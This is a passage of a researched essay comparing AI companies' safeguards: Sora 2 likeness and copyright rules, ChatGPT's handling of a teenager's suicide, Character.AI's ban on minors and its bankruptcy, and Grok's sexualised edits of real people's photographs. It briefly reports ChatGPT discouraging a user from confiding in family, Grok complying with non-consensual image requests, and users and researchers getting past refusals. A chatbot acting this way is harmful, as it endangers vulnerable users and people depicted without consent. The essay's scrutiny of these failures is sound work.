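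In the same post, OpenAI relaxed another protection by letting users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they declared that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI said it applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, and stricter ones still to pictures of children. But it no longer required private people to give it their consent directly, while it continued to block public figures who hadn't opted in.

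The worst abuse of people's likenesses mostly took place outside Sora. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a few open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had become the main tools for making realistic non-consensual intimate videos. Sora blocked nudity, so its record can't show how OpenAI would have treated victims of this abuse if there had been many of them on its own app.

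### The Disney deal and the end of Sora

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI and Disney announced a three-year licence for more than 200 characters, including Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader, whom Disney had earlier withheld. According to OpenAI (2025), Disney would invest $1 billion in the company, receive warrants to buy more shares and become a major customer. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. The deal still depended on final contracts and approval by both boards.

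Expected income could therefore explain why OpenAI gave the studios control. Altman announced the new controls and the revenue sharing in the same post, so he was thinking about money from the first week. But he planned for OpenAI to pay the owners, and even in the Disney deal OpenAI wasn't going to collect a licence fee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants. OpenAI stood to gain capital, a customer and lawful use of characters that its users loved.

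This motive is hard to separate from pressure. Disney could sell permission only because it could also refuse it, and its refusal was credible because copyright owners can sue for statutory damages. YouTube's Content ID had likewise turned the platform's most dangerous opponents into business partners. Most people's faces have no such market value. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul was an exception. His cameo drew over a billion views in six days, according to Rosenberg in *Forgiveness Before Permission*. Paul then announced that he was an investor in OpenAI.

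On 24 March 2026, a day after the post about family photographs, OpenAI said it was closing Sora. The Disney deal ended too. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January and that Disney and OpenAI had exchanged no money. OpenAI said that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would focus on robotics research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. The app was gone by 26 April. Public Citizen had wanted Sora withdrawn, but OpenAI apparently withdrew it for commercial reasons. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) reported complaints from civil society groups that the closure left people harmed by the videos without redress.

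### Which explanations fit

The consent rule for living people is the best evidence against the view that safeguards follow only stakeholder power. It covered everyone from the first day, and the limit on uploading photographs protected people who had no talent agent and had not complained. That limit also restricted what users could make, and OpenAI later lifted it to give them more creative freedom. Concern about harm, or the beliefs of OpenAI's staff, explains these protections better than fear of Hollywood does.

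OpenAI may still have protected living people partly to pre-empt objections from actors. Actors had gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and OpenAI had supported the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorised digital replicas, since 2024, so it knew that the actors' union cared about the issue. Most US states also give people some control over commercial use of their likeness, which was another reason to protect them. Once OpenAI had decided to protect actors, one rule for all living people may have been simpler than deciding who counted as famous.

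Characters pose the opposite problem for explanations based on pressure or law. Film studios had the strongest legal rights and some of the best lawyers, yet OpenAI's original rule protected them less than it protected an unknown user. OpenAI seems to have misjudged how much the studios would tolerate. Between 30 September and 3 October, copyright law didn't change, and blocking a cartoon character presumably didn't become any easier. But the owners' reaction changed, and OpenAI learned more about what users would make, including SpongeBob as a Nazi. Pressure therefore explains the reversal better than it explains the original rule.

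Legal protection for a dead person's likeness varies by state. In California, heirs control a public figure's likeness for 70 years (Michigan Public, 2025), while some states recognise no such right. OpenAI offered to consider requests from any public figure's estate, whatever the state, which in some states went beyond the law. But it left up videos of public figures whose representatives didn't ask.

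## Copyright and suicide in the rules of ChatGPT and Character.AI

OpenAI's rules for Sora 2 treated groups of people differently. One family has compared in court how the company's rules for ChatGPT treat two harms, copied text and suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death.

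In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that requests for copyrighted material "triggered categorical refusal", while OpenAI relegated suicide to a part of its rules headed "Take extra care in risky situations". They also allege that OpenAI already blocked requests for song lyrics and film scripts automatically, so it could have made ChatGPT end dangerous conversations but chose not to.

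These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI denies liability. But OpenAI publishes its rules, so anyone can check the lawyers' claims about them.

### OpenAI's rules from 2022 to 2025

The oldest version is a set of guidelines that OpenAI dated July 2022 (Fortune, 2023). The family's lawyers reproduce its list of inappropriate requests, which the chatbot was supposed to refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The list has seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political campaigning and malware. It doesn't include copyright. OpenAI therefore had a written rule about self-harm before it had any published rule about lyrics, whereas one would expect the reverse if it had protected the powerful first.

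The lawyers say the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. But the text they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a user who tells a chatbot that he wants to die isn't obviously asking for any of that.

| Version | Self-harm | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts it | Not on the list |
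| May 2024 | Never encourage or enable it, but don't quit conversations about mental health | Refuse to reproduce protected works such as lyrics |
| February 2025 | The same ban, now under "Take extra care in risky situations" | The same ban, now under "Do not generate disallowed content" |
| October 2025 | The ban also covers indirect signs of danger, delusions and mania | The same ban |

In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the first *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists its six main rules, including one to respect creators and their rights. The ban on encouraging self-harm is in the full text, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), under a heading that mostly concerns weapons. Copyright was therefore more prominent, but neither users nor outside developers could override either rule.

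From February 2025, OpenAI put the copyright and self-harm bans under different headings, as the lawyers say, but gave both the same top level of authority. The section on self-harm still said that the model "must not encourage or enable" it, and gave a sample refusal of a question about methods. *News Alert* (2025), the legal team's summary of the amended complaint, is therefore wrong that OpenAI downgraded the self-harm ban to an instruction to take care. The copyright rule was weaker in one respect, because the model could translate or summarise protected text that a user had pasted in. OpenAI made no such exception for self-harm.

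The lawyers have a better argument about another instruction. Since May 2024 OpenAI had told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed their mental health. The lawyers call this an unresolvable contradiction, because the model had to keep talking about suicide without encouraging it. In principle the model could do both, since the February 2025 rules ranked the ban on encouraging suicide above the advice to keep talking, and a model can refuse one question without leaving the conversation. But it may not be able to do this reliably for months.

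None of these documents proves how ChatGPT behaved. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the *Model Spec* in that form, and in February 2025 that its models did not fully reflect the new version. The lawyers point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April, after the February revision. But his condition was also getting worse, so his chats alone can't show how much of the increase, if any, was due to the revision.

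### Where the copyright limits came from

Copyright owners began suing chatbot developers between the 2022 guidelines and the first *Model Spec*. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. A February 2025 report from the Verge, which Techyes copied, linked OpenAI's copyright rule to that lawsuit and its self-harm rule to a death involving Character.AI, a rival chatbot. The timing makes the link to the lawsuit plausible, but the death can't explain where the self-harm rule came from, because OpenAI already had one in 2022.

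Anthropic's case shows more directly how a lawsuit can shape a safeguard. In October 2023 Universal Music, Concord and other music publishers sued the company, alleging that its chatbot Claude reproduced the lyrics of hundreds of their songs. In January 2025 a federal judge approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. Anthropic also had to investigate if the publishers notified it that the guardrails had failed. The agreement didn't settle whether Anthropic could train its models on lyrics, and in March 2025 the judge declined to stop it from doing so before trial.

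The agreement made Anthropic answerable to a court if it dropped its lyrics filter. Users at risk of suicide had no comparable agreement with any developer. Even the publishers, who were rich and well organised, needed 15 months and a federal lawsuit to get theirs.

Copyright refusals also fail fairly often. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over nine well-known German songs, brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced them, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who made the requests. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

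Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues found the same weakness with books in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They tested chatbots from four companies and recovered long, nearly exact passages of famous novels from some of them. One model produced almost an entire book after the researchers got round its safeguards, while another mostly refused to go beyond the first chapter. The other two reproduced text without the researchers having to get round any safeguards. An earlier study by Cooper and colleagues (2025) looked at models that anyone can download, and found that they had barely memorised most books but had memorised a few very popular ones almost completely.

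"Categorical refusal" therefore describes what OpenAI intended better than what chatbots do. The safeguards against both harms are strict as written but sometimes fail in practice. The consequences of failure are very different, though, because a publisher can be compensated for a copied verse, while a person who dies by suicide cannot.

### Failures in long conversations

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages as self-harm content. According to the complaint, 23 of these were flagged with more than 90% confidence, and the weekly number of flagged messages rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. No safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

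OpenAI replied to the lawsuit in November 2025. All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that he got around its safety features. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* had already warned that the family's first complaint hardly mentioned the chatbot's attempts to refer him to other people. It also noted that Adam had routinely told the model his questions were for a story.

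The defence is relevant, because a chatbot that directed him to help 100 times did not always ignore the risk. But if both sides' figures are right, ChatGPT mentioned suicide roughly 12 times for each time it directed him to help. Its other replies matter even more. The complaint quotes some that discouraged him from confiding in his family, and a hundred correct responses don't make up for a few such replies at the worst moments.

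On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, a spokesperson said the company's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*, 2025).

OpenAI's own tests support this. The complaint cites results that the company published in August 2025 for GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. GPT-4o responded safely 100% of the time when testers asked for self-harm instructions in a single prompt, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The second test may also have used harder prompts, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole drop. Either way, a company that looked only at the single-prompt result would have thought the problem was solved.

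Long use is dangerous even if a safeguard never degrades. Suppose that each reply has a one-in-1,000 chance of being seriously harmful. Someone who receives five replies has about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, while someone who receives 1,000 has a 63% chance. The people who talk to a chatbot most are therefore exposed to the most failures, and some of them talk to it that much because they have nobody else.

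Song lyrics are much easier to handle than suicide risk, because software can compare a draft reply with a database of songs and block a close match. To recognise a crisis, the software has to distinguish someone in danger from a novelist or a worried friend, sometimes by connecting remarks made weeks apart.

This difference in difficulty is the best argument against the family's comparison, but the 377 flagged messages weaken that argument because OpenAI's software had detected many of the warning signs. According to the complaint, the software also missed an important one when it gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero. The lawyers' case would be stronger if they could show what OpenAI's staff knew about such flags and why the company hadn't made them trigger any intervention.

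Acting on flags is hard partly because there are so many users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is 1.2 million people. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 9.2 million people a week, of whom about one in eight would be at risk. OpenAI could easily show all of them a helpline number, but it could hardly telephone 9.2 million families, and many of those calls would frighten or endanger people who needed no help.

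Altman has also estimated that 1,500 people a week may have talked to ChatGPT about suicide and then died by suicide. This was a guess based on the number of suicides worldwide and the share of people who use ChatGPT. *News Alert* presents it as an admission, but it doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to any of the deaths. Both figures do show that OpenAI knew this group was large, far larger than the number of music publishers.

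### Whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss suicide

The Raines' lawyers want OpenAI to restore what they describe as a flat refusal. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team had told the New York Times that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off users who discuss suicide, because users find being cut off jarring. The model was supposed to keep talking and direct them to helplines.

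There is a clinical case for this. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies, and none found that asking people about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts, though many people fear that it will. Someone who has just disclosed such thoughts for the first time may also take a refusal as rejection and not try again. But the 13 studies covered questions from researchers and clinicians, so they can't show that it is safe to spend hours each night discussing suicide with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user.

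ChatGPT could respond to suicidal thoughts with a short reply that directs the person to help, rather than refusing or continuing the conversation. In September 2025 a group of clinicians published an open letter, which the complaint cites, recommending that ChatGPT say that it isn't human, that it can't provide the support the user needs, and that the user should contact someone they trust or a crisis line.

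The comparison with copyright is weak here. When ChatGPT refuses to print a song's lyrics, it can still discuss the song's themes, so the user loses very little. The lawyers want it to end any conversation about suicide, which is stricter than OpenAI's rule for lyrics and might hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. The comparison works better for information about suicide methods, which OpenAI's rules also required ChatGPT to refuse. The complaint's most serious allegation is that ChatGPT supplied that information anyway.

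### Changes to ChatGPT after the lawsuit

OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. OpenAI said it would also notify parents if it detected signs that a teenager was in acute distress. The family's lawyers objected that the controls were optional, so they wouldn't protect a teenager whose parents didn't know about the chatbot. The lawyers also said a Washington Post reporter had bypassed the controls within minutes.

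Other measures didn't depend on parents. OpenAI (2025) began using its slower reasoning models to answer messages that showed acute distress. In its October 2025 rules, it told the model to respond to indirect remarks about suicide, such as a user suggesting that everyone would be better off without them, as it would to open ones. In December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 after the American Psychological Association reviewed a draft. In January 2026, it started estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and applied the stricter settings to those it judged to be minors. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February.

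The timing suggests that the lawsuit and the publicity mattered. Adam died in April 2025, and journalists had been writing about troubling conversations with chatbots for months, but most of these protections came after August. Some must have been in development before then, since a company can't build age estimation in a few weeks.

OpenAI also worried that the protections made ChatGPT worse for its other users. On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the lawsuit, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He announced that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases because it had new tools to deal with the serious problems. Refusing to print lyrics also annoys users, but it doesn't change the tone of every personal conversation. The effect on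 other users therefore explains some of the difference between the two safeguards.

The families have since become better organised. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families in a San Francisco court waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't.

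Coordination reduces the effort and expense of organising, which Olson thought would keep such a group from forming. A devastating loss gives each family its own reason to sue, and lawyers can share evidence among the cases. But bereaved families are only a small part of the population at risk. Users who come close to suicide and recover may never tell anyone that a chatbot was involved.

### Disney and the Garcia family

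Character.AI received complaints from both kinds of groups. Its users talk to chatbots that play characters, many of which other users invented. Some imitate celebrities or cartoon heroes, and others present themselves as therapists.

In September 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. Within about two weeks, and without being sued, the company had removed Mickey Mouse, Captain America, Luke Skywalker and others, though reporters could still find a few Disney characters. Character.AI said that rightsholders could decide how people interacted with their characters.

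Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after forming an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. The company took several smaller steps before it stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, 13 months after the lawsuit.

| Date | Pressure on Character.AI | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
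| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announces a pop-up with a suicide helpline, a reminder after an hour of use, clearer notices that characters aren't real, and less suggestive content for minors |
| December 2024 | Two families in Texas sue | Introduces a separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | Lawsuits continue | Offers parents a weekly email showing how long a teenager used the app and with which characters |
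| October 2025 | More families have sued, and federal and state officials have begun to act | Announces the ban, with a daily limit of two hours in the meantime |
| November 2025 | | Ends open-ended chat for users under 18 |

Character.AI responded to Garcia, a bereaved mother, at least as fast as it did to Disney. It announced its first changes on the day her lawsuit became public. Disney seems to have fared better because it got what it wanted in two weeks, while the most expensive change Garcia sought took 13 months.

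Disney asked Character.AI to delete a set of named characters. Staff could find most of them with a search, and users had millions of others to talk to. A ban on minors, by contrast, meant giving up customers and checking users' ages, which until then the company had largely let users declare themselves. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), more than 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts were registered to minors. The ban therefore affected about a tenth of its American accounts, as well as children who had lied about their age and adults whom the company might mistake for children.

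The company also quickly granted a request from Garcia that was easy to meet. In March 2025 she found chatbots on the site that imitated her dead son, and Character.AI removed them after her lawyers complained. This suggests that the size of the demand mattered as well as who made it. It doesn't show how the company would have treated an unknown parent, because Garcia already had lawyers and national publicity.

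Cost alone can't explain the ban, because it was no cheaper in November 2025 than a year earlier, while the pressure on Character.AI had grown. A federal judge had let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI, OpenAI and other companies about how their chatbots affected children. On 13 October California's governor signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users. On 28 October two senators proposed a federal ban on AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day.

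California's law didn't require companies to exclude minors from open-ended chat, so Character.AI's ban counts as a voluntary safeguard. It looks like pre-emption, although the company was also responding to lawsuits it might lose. The growth in harm is a weaker explanation. More families had come forward by late 2025, but Character.AI had known since at least October 2024 that a child who used its product had died.

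The potential liability to Disney was also easier to estimate. Disney could seek statutory damages, while Garcia had to persuade a court that a chatbot was a product and that its design had contributed to her son's death. Nobody had won such a case. A company advised by careful lawyers would therefore have taken Disney's letter more seriously than Garcia's claim, even if it cared more about the death.

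### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states. They didn't disclose the terms. The settlements avoided a trial and left open whether a developer is liable for what a chatbot tells a suicidal child. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, alleging it had endangered children.

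Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They were concerned that the company's limits on minors were incomplete, that nothing compelled it to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

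A buyer in financial difficulty would have an obvious reason to readmit children, who held a tenth of the company's accounts. A buyer could also bring back Mickey Mouse, but Disney could then sue the new owner under copyright law, while children would depend largely on state officials to act for them.

The bankruptcy has also created a danger none of the safeguards addressed. Character.AI planned to auction its platform on 1 December along with users' private conversations, many of them about mental health. Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) announced on 18 November that the state had secured an independent monitor to review the data sale. Days later Oregon objected that the plan still didn't require a buyer to protect the data, and TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported that the coalition had grown to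 42 attorneys general.

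## Photographs of real people undressed by Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, strangers asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on X. Many of the people pictured had only posted a photograph of themselves, whereas Character.AI's users had chosen to talk to its chatbots.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok. xAI and X have had the same owner since March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over both in February 2026. The victims were mostly women, living in many countries, and few were famous. They had no association or union to represent them, so the pressure explanation predicts that xAI would do little until someone more powerful took up their cause.

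### From the edit button to the restrictions

People could use Grok's image tool privately inside X, through its separate app and website, or by tagging its public X account, @Grok, which posted the picture where anyone could see it. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the @Grok account had been able to edit pictures since about April 2025, and on 23–24 December xAI added a button that let X users edit any image they saw there, including other people's photographs.

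The companies told the commissioner they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. Three days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

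| Date | Outside pressure | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | | Add the edit button |
| 28 December | Users complain publicly | Start a crisis protocol and search for offending posts |
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors | |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X | |
| 8 January | Italy's privacy regulator issues a warning | Limit image-making through @Grok to paying users, and block some sexual requests |
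| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Announce that @Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |

Officials had therefore acted before either restriction. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that Grok faced a backlash from governments around the world by 6 January. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026), Ofcom had given X until 9 January to explain itself. X introduced the limit to paying users on 8 January. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes that limit as a response to the Indonesian and Malaysian bans, but the bans came two or three days later,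 so they can only have influenced the second restriction.

Lawsuits played a smaller part than they did at Character.AI. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, did not sue xAI over sexualised pictures of herself until 15 January, the day after the second restriction. By then several governments had shown they could investigate X or block Grok in their countries, which no individual victim could do.

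The companies had started work on 28 December. Better filters take time to build, but X could have limited the feature to paying users or switched it off without them. It took 11 days to limit the feature and never switched it off. On 6 January, its head of product announced that X had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images.

xAI had also foreseen the danger in writing. Its privacy assessment recognised that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the occasional sexual deepfake a "low" risk. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI hadn't considered what would happen if large numbers of users tried it at once. A company acting on expected harm would have reconsidered that rating before putting an edit button on every photograph on X.

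### Three estimates of the number of images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. With the help of AI, CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

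The figure for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 pictures. Even if CCDH classified every picture correctly, the total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 because of sampling error.

A larger problem is that the 3 million estimate covers all sexualised images, not just non-consensual ones. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as more explicit ones. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell an altered photograph of a real woman from a picture of an invented one, or whether the person shown had agreed. Some adult performers had asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as advertising. The number of non-consensual images must therefore be lower than 3 million.

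Conger and colleagues made a narrower estimate for The New York Times. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. This estimate doesn't show whether the women consented either.

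The best evidence on consent comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics. Of the replies in which users tagged Grok, 97.5% were to somebody else's post. That figure includes replies that only asked Grok a question, but it suggests that few users were editing photographs they had posted themselves. Of 20,000 images from the last week of December, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and only 6% showed public figures whom the software could recognise. Bouchaud concluded that most of the rest were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

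Even on a cautious reading, the number of victims was very large. If only a tenth of the 1.8 million images were non-consensual, that would still be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though those took more work to make and were generally more explicit.

### Whether the restrictions worked

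The January restrictions made a large difference on X itself. Conger and colleagues report that limiting image generation to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. By 13–14 January, close to 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal clothing, down from more than half in late December. X told the Canadian commissioner that Grok's sexual content violations had fallen by about half, but didn't say what the total had been.

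Removal was slower. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January.

Grok's safeguards were weaker away from its public account. xAI told the commissioner that it had extended its protections to its own app and website on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images there in private. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and told Grok that the person pictured hadn't agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, a drop that could easily be due to chance with so few requests. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity,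 so the test can't show how Grok would have handled the worst requests.

X's announcement of 14 January, which Kapoor (2026) quotes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, contained two measures. X banned editing real people into revealing clothes through the @Grok account everywhere. It also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The second measure is legal compliance, but the editing ban was a voluntary safeguard in much of the world. In the United States, for instance, the Take It Down Act covers intimate images and probably doesn't reach a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini. Pressure from governments explains the editing ban better than any existing legal duty does.

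In June, people were still using Grok to make explicit pictures and videos of women without their consent and host them on xAI's own site, according to WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026). Reporters checked hundreds of public links and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos of women, including several celebrities and a member of Congress. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI took down the links they had found.

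The links weren't a random sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how common the images were or to compare June with January. They do count against a simple version of the pressure explanation, because famous people seem to have fared little better than anyone else on Grok, even though film stars and politicians have lawyers and publicity. OpenAI, by contrast, had given actors stronger filters on Sora 2 within three weeks.

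The limit to paying users is the hardest measure to judge. It deterred casual abuse and made abusers easier to identify, and by March xAI had extended it to most image generation on its app and website. But it was also the only safeguard that could earn the company money, and Virginia's attorney general later complained that it "simply made that generation profitable".

### Regulators, investors and state lawsuits

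The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published his findings on 11 June. He concluded that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's photographs without valid consent, and that more than ten days was too long to wait for technical restrictions. He recommended that they suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that its safeguards worked. The companies refused, but accepted his recommendations to send him quarterly reports and annual audits by an independent third party. He has no power to issue orders or impose penalties, and has asked for both.

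Investors also had reason to pay attention, because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had set aside $530 million as of December 2025 for potential litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports that SpaceX gave a figure of $354 million in August. That sum also covers disputes over privacy and intellectual property (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). It includes only losses that SpaceX considered probable and could estimate, so the eventual bill could be much higher.

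The Jerusalem Post reported that SpaceX hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion. The August reserve is about 0.02% of that, a small price for a company that values growth. In the same filing, SpaceX warned that regulators' inquiries could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". The company may therefore worry more about governments that can close a market than about plaintiffs who can win damages.

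On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries under their consumer protection laws. Oregon accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while knowingly leaving out necessary safeguards (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. According to Nanguneri's *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (2026), Oregon wants the company to give up its profits from the tool.

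Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, describes Oregon's case in more detail. The state alleges that xAI skipped protections that other developers treat as standard, such as adequate testing before release, filters on both requests and results, and independent evaluation. It also cites a rise in X and xAI's reports of suspected child exploitation to a national hotline, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The rise is ambiguous evidence because the companies were also searching harder for such material in January.

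SpaceX replied that the people who made these images had deliberately broken its rules and worked hard to get past its safeguards, and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. Some users did try to get past the safeguards. But Grok complied with most of the Reuters reporters' requests even when they told it that the person hadn't consented.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies must build adequate technical safeguards against such images into an AI system before offering it in the EU (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Blocking these images in the EU is now a legal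 requirement, so it no longer counts as a voluntary safeguard there.

For adults, the ban covers only realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). On a plain reading, a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini shows neither, so many of the images that CCDH counted may remain lawful under the ban. xAI's own restriction on @Grok goes further than the ban.

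The EU's ban will also be hard to enforce, because nudification sites have no reputation to protect and may have no offices in Europe. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU. The ban was then one day old, which is too soon to judge it.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new ban. The Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks its services create, but none of the three annual reports X had published under it assessed Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, and in December Vergnolle was still waiting to see whether it would lead to meaningful penalties. If it doesn't, companies will have little reason to fear the new ban.

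### Why other developers refused

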